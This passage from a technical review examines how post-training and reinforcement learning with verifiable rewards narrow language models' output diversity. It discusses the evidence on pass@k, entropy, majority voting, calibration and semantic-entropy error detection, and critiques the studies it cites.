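The average embedding distance over the 15 tasks fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The Vendi score, computed from the same embeddings, fell from about 3.4 effective responses to 1.8. On GSM8K, Think's score was 1.3, so its 16 responses had little more variety of meaning than a single response.

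Wording often changed in the opposite direction. In the final Think model, the length-corrected count of distinct token sequences rose on ten tasks and fell on five. For stories it rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that post-trained models express nearly identical content in varied words. But part of the rise could come from less repetition. Repetition lowers the count, and base models often repeat themselves, as the Conjecture researchers saw in their tests.

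The rise in varied wording also didn't occur on the tasks most like those in the calibration studies of reasoning. On GSM8K and algebra problems, the measure of varied wording fell from 0.45 to 0.32 as meanings also became less varied. Proskurina and colleagues similarly found that rationales for multiple-choice answers shared more phrases after post-training.

Responses with similar embeddings can still make opposing claims. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier to judge whether responses contradicted or supported one another. A score above 1 means that contradictions outweighed support. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested topics, Think's embedding distance fell by 78%, but its contradiction score fell only from 1.09 to 1.04. Instruct's score fell to 0.95. Think's responses may therefore still have taken different positions, although the classifier can't distinguish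 a range of views from incoherence.

### Responses without their reasoning traces

Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity only in the Think models' final responses, not in their reasoning traces. The base model writes no separate trace, so any working it shows is in its response. On mathematics problems, the study therefore compares the base model's working with the write-up a Think model produces after reasoning.

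This limits what the 62% loss can show about reasoning. If a model solves a geometry problem with coordinates in some traces and classical theorems in others, but always presents a short solution in the same format, its final responses could be nearly identical. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the diversity of final answers, not of reasoning paths. Choraria and colleagues compared reasoning traces in the Olmo 3 family and found less variety in the instruct model than in the base model.

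Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without a reasoning trace by starting each output with an empty reasoning block. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points, but embedding distance barely changed, from 0.051 to 0.052. In algebra, accuracy fell by 28 points and distance rose only from 0.062 to 0.064. Without a trace, any working has to appear in the response, so this suggests that the models' visible solutions are also uniform. However, the developers trained these models to reason first, and their traces may vary more than the solutions they write without them.

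In Karouzos and colleagues' own summarization results, suppressing the trace restored much of the lost diversity, although they conclude that it never does. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts, the final Think model's embedding distance rose from 0.161 to 0.323, recovering about 84% of the diversity lost from the base model's 0.353. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, recovering about 69% of the loss from the base model's 0.279. The summaries also became worse. A language model judge preferred Think's TL;DR summaries to the reference summaries 38% of the time with reasoning and 13% without it. For the news articles, the rate fell from 98% to 50%. Some of the recovered diversity may therefore have come from poor summaries.

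### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, examined how many plausible ways a model has to continue at each step. For a text Y of N tokens written in response to a prompt x, they define the branching factor as

B = exp(H(Y|x) / N),

where H is measured with natural logarithms. This is the number of equally likely next tokens that would produce the same average uncertainty. A model that chose evenly among four tokens at every step would have a branching factor of 4. If it always chose between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the branching factor would be about 1.4.

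The branching factor was estimated from 50 samples per prompt for Llama-2 and Llama-3 models on multiple-choice questions, news, stories and other tasks. Base models typically had branching factors two to five times those of their post-trained versions. The gap could be much larger at the start of a response, where the branching factor fell from 12 to 1.2 after post-training in one case. Post-training affected the branching factor much more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt did.

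Even a branching factor of 1.2 allows for variety, because the choices multiply. Over 100 tokens, it gives 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 80 million, equally likely texts. For their estimates, Yang and colleagues also sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. A token with a 92% probability therefore counts as the only choice, which can make a post-trained model look more deterministic than it is.

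The branching factor usually fell as a response grew longer, in both base and post-trained models. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens, the branching factor rose sharply, then fell again as the model continued. Models therefore become more predictable as they condition on their own text, even without post-training. To separate this effect from that of training, the researchers compared models at the same position. On MMLU, models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length, still had lower branching factors than ordinary instruct models.

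Whether SFT or DPO reduced diversity more depended on the model. In a story-writing test of the older OLMo 2 family, SFT reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's branching factor by 42.3%, and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO reduced it more, by 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. In a separate RLHF project with public checkpoints, the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after SFT, then to 2.17 with either DPO or PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method for RLHF. A version of DPO that repeatedly collected preferences on the model's latest outputs preserved more variety. SFT was the main source of loss in two of these three cases, while the early work had focused on RLHF.

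Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mainly steers a model towards narrow paths that the base model already contains, through opening words such as "Sure". They let a Llama-3-70B base model write most of each response, but had a smaller instruct model supply a word whenever the base model's top choice had a low probability. Most of these words came early, and the base model's branching factor then fell. This fits their explanation, but the instruct model supplied words exactly where the base model was undecided, so words without any instruct style might have had a similar effect. Showing that style is responsible would require testing such words as well.

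They also resampled the rest of a distilled model's response from its 25th or 200th token, and accuracy dropped substantially. They interpret this as evidence that the model had committed to one path. But the drop is puzzling, because a new continuation from the same model under the same settings should on average be as accurate as the original. The choice of responses or another detail of the test may have caused the drop, so it is weak evidence of commitment.

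For reasoning at a lower temperature, the difference in branching factor was small. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, with step-by-step reasoning at a temperature of 0.6, the factor was 1.31 for the Llama-3-70B base model and 1.28 for its instruct version. But the difference compounds over a long response, and after 100 tokens the base model has about ten times as many effective texts.

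Some of those additional texts are wrong. When Yang and colleagues raised the temperature to 1 and allowed all tokens, the base model's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while the instruct model's fell from 78.5% to 75.9%. The branching factor counts plausible continuations whether or not they lead to a correct answer, so a lower branching factor could reflect fewer errors, fewer methods or less varied wording.

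### Lost errors and less varied correct responses

Wrong responses can differ from each other and from correct ones in many ways, so a model that makes fewer errors can become less diverse overall even if its correct responses are as varied as before. To separate this effect from a loss of variety among correct responses, Karouzos and colleagues measured the embedding distance among all 16 responses and then among only the correct ones.

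On GSM8K, the distance among all responses fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model, a loss of 0.121. Among correct responses, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a loss of 0.085, so about 70% of the overall loss remained when incorrect responses were excluded. The table compares the shares the paper reports with those calculated from its averages for the final Instruct model.

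| Task | Reported share of the loss that remains among correct responses | Share calculated for final Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements) | 83% | 91% |
| GSM8K | 57–64%, mathematics tasks | 65% |
| MATH-Algebra | 57–64%, mathematics tasks | 70% |
| MATH-Geometry | 57–64%, mathematics tasks | 60% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% | 62% |
| HumanEval (programming problems) | under 10% | 10% |

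The shares for MBPP differ considerably, perhaps because the paper averaged over other checkpoints, but the broader pattern is clearer. Removing errors accounts for hardly any of the diversity loss on IFEval, roughly a third in mathematics, and nearly all of the measured loss on HumanEval. The rest of the loss in mathematics is narrowing among correct responses.

The HumanEval result needs particular caution. The paper gives the base model's accuracy as 1.6% in one place and 18% in another, and either figure leaves few correct programs to compare. The method also needs at least two correct responses to a question, so it mostly measures the base model on questions that are easier for it. If those questions have fewer possible solutions, the method underestimates how varied the base model's correct responses could be and how much variety post-training removes.

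For code, Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of correct programs, which is closer to comparing their methods. On MBPP, structural distance fell from 0.927 in the base model to 0.590 in Think and 0.693 in Instruct. On HumanEval, it fell from 0.590 to 0.531 in Think and stayed almost the same in Instruct, at 0.593.

Correct responses to a mathematics problem share an answer, so the narrowing among them is a fall in H(R|A), the diversity that remains once the answer is fixed. A model can become certain of the answer without losing this diversity. These measurements don't show how much of the loss is in the methods models use and how much is in the way they present their solutions.

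### Whether useful variety survives

Some researchers argue that overall measures of diversity exaggerate the harm from post-training. According to Karouzos and colleagues, *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that preference-tuned models retain higher diversity among high-quality outputs. This finding appears to conflict with the narrowing among correct responses in Olmo 3, but the result can depend on how a measure accounts for quality.

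Suppose a base model solves a problem 10% of the time, and its correct solutions are split evenly between two methods. A post-trained model solves it 90% of the time, but nine out of ten of its correct solutions use the same method. The base model's correct solutions are more varied, with an entropy over methods of 1 bit compared with 0.47 bits for the post-trained model. But someone who wants several good solutions would do better with the post-trained model, because ten samples from it have a 61% chance of including correct solutions by both methods, compared with about 15% for the base model.

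This advantage shrinks when the base model is already fairly accurate. On GSM8K, the Olmo 3 base model answered correctly a little more than half the time, so 16 samples usually included several correct responses. Narrowing among correct responses is then more likely to reduce the number of different solutions a user sees.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, also question whether post-training discards anything useful. Karouzos and colleagues cite them for the view that the apparent collapse in diversity is just quality control, and reply that this is true of some tasks but not others. Lake, Choi and Durrett's title suggests another possibility, because "Overton pluralism" means covering the range of reasonable views in a single response. If a base model gives one of three arguments in each response and a post-trained model gives all three every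 time, the responses become more alike but users lose no arguments.

An average distance between responses can't distinguish this case from one in which two of the arguments have disappeared. Karouzos and colleagues concede that their measures don't show which perspectives a model has lost. In creative writing, their judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although the stories had become much more alike. This change helps a user who wants one good story but may not help someone who wants ten different ones.

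### Gains from voting

Majority voting helps only when a model's answers vary and the right one is the most common. With 16 samples per problem on GSM8K, voting raised the Olmo 3 base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points, from 56.0% to 80.4%. RL-Zero models gained 22 to 26 points, but the final Think model gained only 0.4 points and reached 93.4%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's small gain to its nearly identical correct responses. A simpler explanation is that Think was already right 93% of the time without voting, so there were few errors to correct.

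A fairer comparison uses models with similar accuracy. On algebra, Think without its reasoning traces and RL-Zero trained on mathematics both had an accuracy of about 49%. Voting raised accuracy by 7 points for Think and 15 points for RL-Zero, whose correct responses were about twice as diverse. Karouzos and colleagues infer that diversity among correct responses determines how much a model benefits from repeated sampling.

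But different correct solutions all count as votes for the same answer, so their diversity can't directly improve the result of a vote. The gain from voting depends on how often the model is right and how its wrong answers are spread. On CRUXEval, voting raised Think's accuracy by 13.6 points and Instruct's by only 3.0, although Instruct's correct responses were more diverse. Models with more varied correct responses may also scatter their errors more widely, which would explain the algebra result.

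On TruthfulQA, voting made every model less accurate, because the questions invite common misconceptions and the most frequent answer was often wrong. Accuracy fell from 10.0% to 8.6% for the base model, from 8.6% to 6.9% for Think and from 8.1% to 8.0% for Instruct. The largest fall, from 12.2% to 8.2%, was in an RL-Zero model that was trained on code and had kept 99% of the base model's diversity on this task, although Karouzos and colleagues say that a collapse of diversity amplifies such voting errors.

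## Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) acts on reasoning more directly than other post-training because the model learns from its own attempts at problems. It usually makes a single attempt more likely to succeed, but over hundreds of attempts the trained model often solves fewer problems than the model it started from. Training makes the model's attempts less varied, removing some correct methods along with errors. The model also becomes more confident in its wrong answers, but no study here measures both calibration and the loss of methods.

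### One round of training

Most of the experiments use GRPO or a close variant. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, set out its steps, which for each problem are:

1. The current model samples a group of responses, often eight or sixteen.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward r_i of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm turns the rewards into advantages, A_i = (r_i − r̄)/s, where r̄ is the group's average reward and s its standard deviation.
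4. Training pushes up the probability of every token in a response with a positive advantage and pushes down every token in a response with a negative one.
5. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, before the model samples again.

If two of eight responses succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one succeeds, its advantage is about 2.65. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A response that reaches the right number by a faulty argument gets the same credit as one that reaches it by a sound argument.

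The clipping rule can favour tokens that are already likely. Under a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 80% can rise to 96% in one round, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several limits. When they raised the upper limit to 28%, token entropy increased instead of falling as usual. Entropy still fell when they removed the limits altogether, so clipping is only part of the cause.

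### Fewer problems solved over many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR by pass@k, with k up to 1,024, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Their mathematics tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and versions of these models that other researchers had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. The base and trained models received the same prompt, without worked examples.

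The trained models did better than the base models at k = 1 on every benchmark, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Two models trained for harder competition problems were nearly 30% ahead of their base models at k = 1 but also fell behind at larger values of k.

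Average accuracy and pass@k can move in opposite directions because training affects problems unevenly. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises the success rate to 100% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 50% while pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models were reaching correct answers by guessing, since a weak model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems and had at least one sound rationale for 24 of them, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the figures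 were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case. The samples are small, but they give no sign that the base models guessed more than the trained models. Guessing is also unlikely to explain success on coding problems, where a program has to pass all its unit tests.

Yue and colleagues also argue that the base models could already do everything their trained versions do. Whether this is true depends on how many attempts are allowed, since a language model gives almost any text some probability. They concede that even random tokens would contain a solution if the number of attempts, k, were astronomically large, and they base their argument on practical numbers of attempts.

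The loss also occurs on the training problems themselves. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, counted the problems that a model had solved at least once during training and compared this with drawing the same number of samples from the starting model. Training was faster at first but eventually solved fewer problems. On problems not yet solved, it also produced fewer distinct answers. The reward gives no gradient on a problem without a success, so the narrowing there must have spread from other problems through shared parameters. (The two procedures leave different problems unsolved, which could account for part of the difference in answers.)

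The drop can appear at much smaller values of k. Ba and colleagues trained three instruct models on GSM8K with GRPO, which lowered both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons with the starting models. They also trained with evolution strategies, using the same kind of reward and a matched amount of computation. This method tries random changes to the model's parameters and moves toward those that earned more reward. It raised average pass@1, pass@16 and pass@32, although it improved pass@1 less than GRPO did. Whether rewarding correct answers reduces pass@k therefore depends partly on how the algorithm uses the reward.

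### Training on problems that the model already solves

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls but dispute what Yue and colleagues infer from it. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the gain in pass@k from a small increase in p is

k(1 − p)^(k−1).

If p is the chance that one sample solves a problem, the derivative of pass@k with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k − 1). At k = 256, this is 256 when p is zero and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p is one in eight. One success in eight samples suggests that p is about one in eight. By this estimate, further training on the problem can make success more reliable but can hardly raise pass@256.

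Such training still makes common correct responses increasingly likely relative to rarer ones, as in the worked policy-gradient step. If this sharpening spreads to other problems, it can remove the unusual responses that the base model needed to solve them.

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems from MATH for 20 epochs. The share of training weight on problems that the model solved in seven or eight of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%. After the fifth epoch, the success rate on the training problems kept rising, from 69% to 77%, while accuracy on held-out problems stayed at about 72%. Between the fifth and twentieth epochs, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

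In both studies, more training of the same kind reduced pass@256. This is some evidence against another possible objection to Yue and colleagues, that their models had too little training to discover anything new. Much longer training on a wider range of problems could still produce a different result.

To test their account, Yuan and colleagues trained separate models, each only on problems with the same number of successes in eight attempts: zero, one, four or eight. Training on the problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower it, with larger drops as the number of successes grew.

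This seems to contradict *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), which argues that a problem with no correct attempts provides nothing to reinforce. GRPO's advantages are indeed all zero in that case, but Yuan and colleagues gave each wrong response a reward of −1, so their model learned to make wrong responses less likely. Because probabilities sum to 1, this makes correct responses more likely on average, even if the model has never sampled one.

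The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of saturation, however, because training on problems with no successes consists entirely of penalties, while training on problems with eight successes out of eight consists entirely of reinforcement. The same pattern would appear if reinforcement narrowed the model's output and penalties didn't, regardless of how well the model already solved the problems. Penalties can also do harm. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, point out that when training lowers the probability of a wrong token, the likeliest alternatives get the largest increases, so a rare but valid continuation gains little.

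Yuan and colleagues also built a practical method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which gives the most weight to problems with no successes and drops those with four or more. The table compares BBG with REINFORCE, a plain policy-gradient method. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Base, pass@1 | Base, pass@256 | REINFORCE, pass@256 | BBG, pass@1 | BBG, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
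| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 75.6 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 37.1 | 78.5 |
| Minerva | 24.4 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 37.1 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

BBG did not reduce pass@256 on any of the four benchmarks, but it clearly exceeded the base model only on AIME, where ten percentage points correspond to three problems. Each method was trained only once. BBG also gives correct responses less weight than wrong ones. A control with the same weighting but no selection of problems still reduced pass@256 on the first three benchmarks, so selecting problems seems to help. BBG's pass@1 was somewhat lower than that of other methods.

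The evidence that ordinary RLVR lets a model solve new problems is weaker than the evidence that it makes the model stop solving old ones. Of 265 held-out problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts, the trained model solved 70 after two epochs. But the base model would also have solved some of them by chance in another 256 attempts. Only three of the 70 had at least five correct samples, the level at which Yuan and colleagues put the probability of a chance result at about 3%. By the last epoch, the trained model could solve 38 of the 265, but it could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could. The base model had solved 32 of those 152 at least five times.

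### Does higher reward have to cost entropy?

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui and colleagues (2025) relate a model's performance R during RLVR to its average token entropy H by a fitted curve,

R = −a·e^H + b,

where a and b depend on the model and the data. Performance rises as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of b − a when no entropy remains. On this view, the model pays for performance with entropy and stops improving once it has none left.

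They also give a formula for how one update changes entropy. For a small policy-gradient step of size η, the change at one position is approximately

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log p, p·A),

where p is a token's probability, A its advantage, and the covariance is taken over the model's own distribution. Entropy falls when likely tokens tend to have positive advantages and rises when likely tokens tend to be mistakes. In the worked policy-gradient step, where the wrong rationale was the most common, entropy rises from about 1.30 to 1.38 bits. The common correct rationale nevertheless gains on the rare one, so the distribution of correct rationales can narrow while total entropy increases.

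Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, confirmed the second formula in 11 training runs with Qwen2.5 models. The formula correctly predicted the direction of the change between checkpoints in 42 of 44 cases, and its predictions of the size of the change had a median error of 12.7%.

Performance can improve without a large drop in entropy. When Jin and colleagues added an adjustable bonus that kept entropy near its starting level, accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose and ended higher than in a run without the bonus. Across checkpoints, entropy had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on coding problems (−0.89) but a moderate positive one on AIME 2024 (0.42). Cui and colleagues fitted their curve to runs without interventions to maintain entropy, so these results don't refute it as a description of ordinary training.

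Yu and colleagues found no consistent ordering either. One algorithm, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training and still reached 71.0% on MATH-500 with the 7-billion-parameter model. GRPO, which kept more entropy, reached 71.8%.

### Fewer errors, fewer methods, more uniform wording

Entropy is a poor guide to performance partly because it falls for several different reasons. Yu and colleagues split the entropy of a whole response into parts. If we leave aside correct answers with faulty reasoning, which they treat separately, the total for a problem is

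H = h(p) + (1 − p)·H_wrong + p·(H_methods + H_wording).

Here p is the chance of success and h(p) is the uncertainty about whether an attempt succeeds. H_wrong is the variety of wrong responses, H_methods the variety of methods among correct ones, and H_wording the variety among correct responses that use the same method.

Suppose a hypothetical model succeeds half the time. It has 16 equally likely wrong responses and two equally likely correct methods, each written in four equally likely ways. The table shows the model's entropy and the effect of changing one thing at a time.

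| Case | Success rate | Correct methods | Wordings per method | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 2 | 4 | 4.5 bits |
| Fewer errors | 90% | 2 | 4 | 3.6 bits |
| Fewer methods | 50% | 1 | 4 | 4.0 bits |
| More uniform wording | 50% | 2 | 1 | 3.5 bits |

For someone who wants alternative solutions, losing a method matters most, but here it lowers entropy the least. A developer who saw only the total drop in entropy could mistake a large improvement in accuracy for a collapse of reasoning.

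Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters under six RLVR algorithms, then grouped correct responses by their core solution strategy and checked the grouping against human judgments. From each group's share they computed an effective number of methods, which is e raised to the entropy over methods. Every algorithm reduced this number, to between 84% and 99.9% of its starting value. GRPO reduced it to 94% in the smaller model and 90% in the larger, while raising MATH-500 accuracy from 48.6% to 63.8% in the smaller model and from 36.0% to 71.8% in the larger. GRPO therefore reduced errors more than it reduced the effective number of methods.

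The percentages could understate the loss. The effective number can't fall below 1, so a problem that starts with 1.2 effective methods keeps 83% of them even if only one method remains. The study also ran each algorithm only once. It didn't measure how much the wording varied within a method, so it can't show how much of the fall in entropy was only more uniform phrasing.

Algorithms that retained more methods tended to have a higher pass@64 on MATH-500. The rank correlation was 0.81 over six algorithms for the smaller model and 1.00 over five for the larger. Yu and colleagues call this result exploratory, which is fair with so few algorithms. A model that solves more problems in 64 attempts may keep more methods because it can use several of them, or both measures may reflect how much training has changed the model.

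### Sudden collapse

Some RLVR runs improve for a long time and then abruptly lose most of their accuracy. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, observed this with five training recipes on Qwen and Phi models and attributed it to a loss of strategies. They define two responses as belonging to the same strategy if an update on one also raises the probability of the other, and if both react similarly to updates on all other responses. On MATH-500, these effects linked responses much more strongly when they used the same recognizable method than when they used different ones.

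They first prove that, under assumptions about step size and response length, training that stays accurate will with high probability put nearly all the probability for each problem on one strategy. They then derive the minimum number of strategies a model needs across a whole set of problems to reach a given accuracy, which rises with accuracy. They conclude that accuracy must eventually fall, because training reduces the variety of strategies that accuracy requires.

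The step from the first result to the second is the weak point. A model that solved every problem by one correct method would be perfectly accurate and still have many strategies across the whole set. The minimum is also known only up to a constant factor, so it is hard to say when a fall from four methods per problem to one would cross it. Huang, Xu and Li make an exception for multiple-choice questions, where their condition that answers vary does not hold.

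Accuracy can also collapse without a loss of strategies if responses stop ending with an answer that the checker can read. In one run in the study by Yu and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its responses had grown to the maximum length, and the share with a final answer in the required box had dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Shortly before the failure, the model still had 93.5% of its effective number of methods.

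### Calibration before and after

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracks the calibration of Qwen3-8B during GRPO training, using eight samples per problem on AIME 2024. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. PCE, a measure of overconfidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. If PCE is close to the average excess of confidence over accuracy, accuracy rose by about half as much as confidence did. The model was already very overconfident before this training, and training somewhat increased its overconfidence. Because nearly all its confidence scores were then close to 1, there was also less room for them to distinguish doubtful answers from the rest.

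In the Tülu 3 series, RLVR likewise only slightly increased the share of high-confidence answers that were wrong. However, that test used factual questions, while RLVR mostly trains on mathematics and code.

Jin and colleagues compared the average token probabilities of correct and wrong responses. GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap between them, so probability became a poorer guide to correctness. A negative entropy bonus, which rewards lower entropy, strengthened both effects, and a positive bonus weakened them. The variety of the model's responses also rose and fell with entropy. Because these runs alter entropy during training, they are more informative than a comparison of finished models. However, the bonus affects confidence and variety at once, so the runs can't show that either causes the other. Average token probability also reflects how predictable a response's wording is, as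 well as how certain the model is about the answer.

Some of the signal remains. When Yu and colleagues compared correct and wrong responses to the same problems, the wrong ones had higher average token entropy in all 12 of their trained models, and the difference was statistically clear in 10.

The results of Song and colleagues suggest how narrower sampling could itself cause overconfidence. If a model gives fewer distinct answers to a problem it still gets wrong, its samples will tend to agree more, which raises agreement confidence without improving accuracy. Song and colleagues counted distinct answers but didn't measure calibration. None of these studies measures both answer calibration and the number of correct methods in the same models, so they can't show whether the models that lose the most methods also become the most overconfident.

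## What narrower sampling costs and gains

Someone who samples one answer per question notices narrower sampling only through its effect on accuracy. It matters more to someone who draws many samples to vote over them, look for signs of error, or pick out a correct one with a checker. When reinforcement learning lowers pass@k at large k, the samples are less likely to include a correct answer for the checker to find. Voting and error detection both depend on disagreement between samples, which post-training often reduces. But some of that disagreement was only noise, and a model without it is more reliable on a single attempt and in long texts.

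### Majority voting

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one with probability 0.6. The right answer wins a vote of five if at least three samples are right, which has a probability of

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.68.

The table gives the chance that the vote is right for other probabilities and a larger vote.

| Chance that one sample is right | Five votes | 25 votes |
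|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 80% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to be chosen, whether it is right or wrong, and changes nothing if the model always gives the same answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that accuracy rises steadily with the number of votes, but the second row is a counterexample. The guide also notes that, with more than two possible answers, voting can succeed even if only 30% of samples are right, provided the wrong samples are spread across different answers. That spread is plausible for arithmetic slips but much less so for popular misconceptions.

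In the original experiments by Wang and colleagues, the weakest model tested, UL2-20B, got nothing right with or without voting on a task that involved joining the last letters of four words. On simple arithmetic problems, voting raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy from 96.2% to 100%, so it had only 3.8 points to gain. The largest gains came where accuracy was between these extremes.

They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the whole response, adjusted for length. On GSM8K, PaLM-540B scored 74.1% with these weights and 74.4% without them. The probabilities were nearly the same for all responses, so they barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The useful information was how often each answer recurred, and a model loses that information if it gives the same answer every time.

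### A vote built into the model

Post-training can remove the gain from voting without making the answers worse. Suppose a base model gives its favoured answer 60% of the time on every two-answer question, and that answer is right on 80% of the questions. Post-training then raises the probability of the favoured answer to 98% and changes nothing else.

| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
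| Accuracy of one sample | 56% | 79% |
| Accuracy of 25 votes | 71% | 80% |
| Average probability of the favoured answer | 60% | 98% |
| Chance that five samples include the right answer, where the favoured one is wrong | 92% | 10% |

One sample from the post-trained model is more accurate than a vote over 25 samples from the base model. In effect, training has made the model give in one sample the answer that voting would have picked. Something similar may have happened in Olmo 3. Its final Think model gained almost nothing from voting on GSM8K, but was more accurate on one attempt than the base model was with a vote over 16.

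The last two rows show the disadvantage of narrower sampling. The base model is underconfident by 20 points, and the post-trained model is overconfident by 18. On questions where the favoured answer is wrong, a user with a checker can usually find the right one among five samples from the base model, but rarely among five from the post-trained model.

This assumes that training makes the base model's most likely answer even more likely. If training instead fixed one answer per question at random, in proportion to the base model's probabilities, accuracy would stay at 56% and voting would no longer help.

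### When varied rationales add evidence

Wang and colleagues compare voting to how a person becomes more confident after reaching the same answer by several methods. The comparison holds only if one method can fail without the others failing too.

Suppose two methods each solve 80% of a set of problems, their errors are unrelated, and each wrong answer is equally likely to be any of ten values. Both methods are right on 64% of the problems and agree on a wrong value on 0.4%, so an answer they agree on is right 99.4% of the time. If the second method's rationale only rewords the first's, the two always agree, and the shared answer is right 80% of the time. If it rewords the first's on half of the problems and the methods' errors are unrelated on the rest, an answer they agree on is right 88% of the time.

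For a given question, one sample from a model doesn't affect the next, so the samples are independent in the sense the voting formula requires. But they all share the model's misconceptions and its misreadings of the question. Forty samples give a good estimate of the model's usual answer, which may still be wrong. Two geometry solutions, one using coordinates and one using classical theorems, are little better than one if both start from the same misread diagram.

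Losing varied rationales for an answer removes evidence only to the extent that their errors were independent. Measures of wording, embedding distance and even method don't show whether errors are independent, because they compare the texts and not the problems on which each approach fails. If a model's answer is already determined before it reasons, five different rationales for that answer provide roughly one piece of evidence.

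### Detecting errors from disagreement

Disagreement between samples can also warn a user that an answer is unreliable. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed a widely used method for this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They looked for what they call confabulations, claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the model would answer differently if sampled again. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may sometimes answer KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

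Semantic entropy is a form of the answer diversity defined earlier. Two answers count as the same if each entails the other, and the main experiments use ten samples. If seven of the ten answers give G12C and three give G12D, the semantic entropy is 0.88 bits, however they are worded. If all ten have the same meaning, it is zero.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of tasks and models. Its average AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that treats every wording as a different answer. All the models were chat or instruct versions from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, so semantic entropy still helped identify wrong answers after post-training. The results don't show whether it would have worked better on the base models.

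The grouping step can also go wrong. When some answers dated a television service's launch to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998, the method counted them as different and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

Farquhar and colleagues say that the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a misconception from its training data. Overconfidence makes such consistency more common. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, ten samples all agree on it in 0.6% of cases, so disagreement almost always reveals the error. If training raises that probability to 95%, all ten agree in 60% of cases, and the error usually goes undetected. At 99%, they all agree in 90% of cases.

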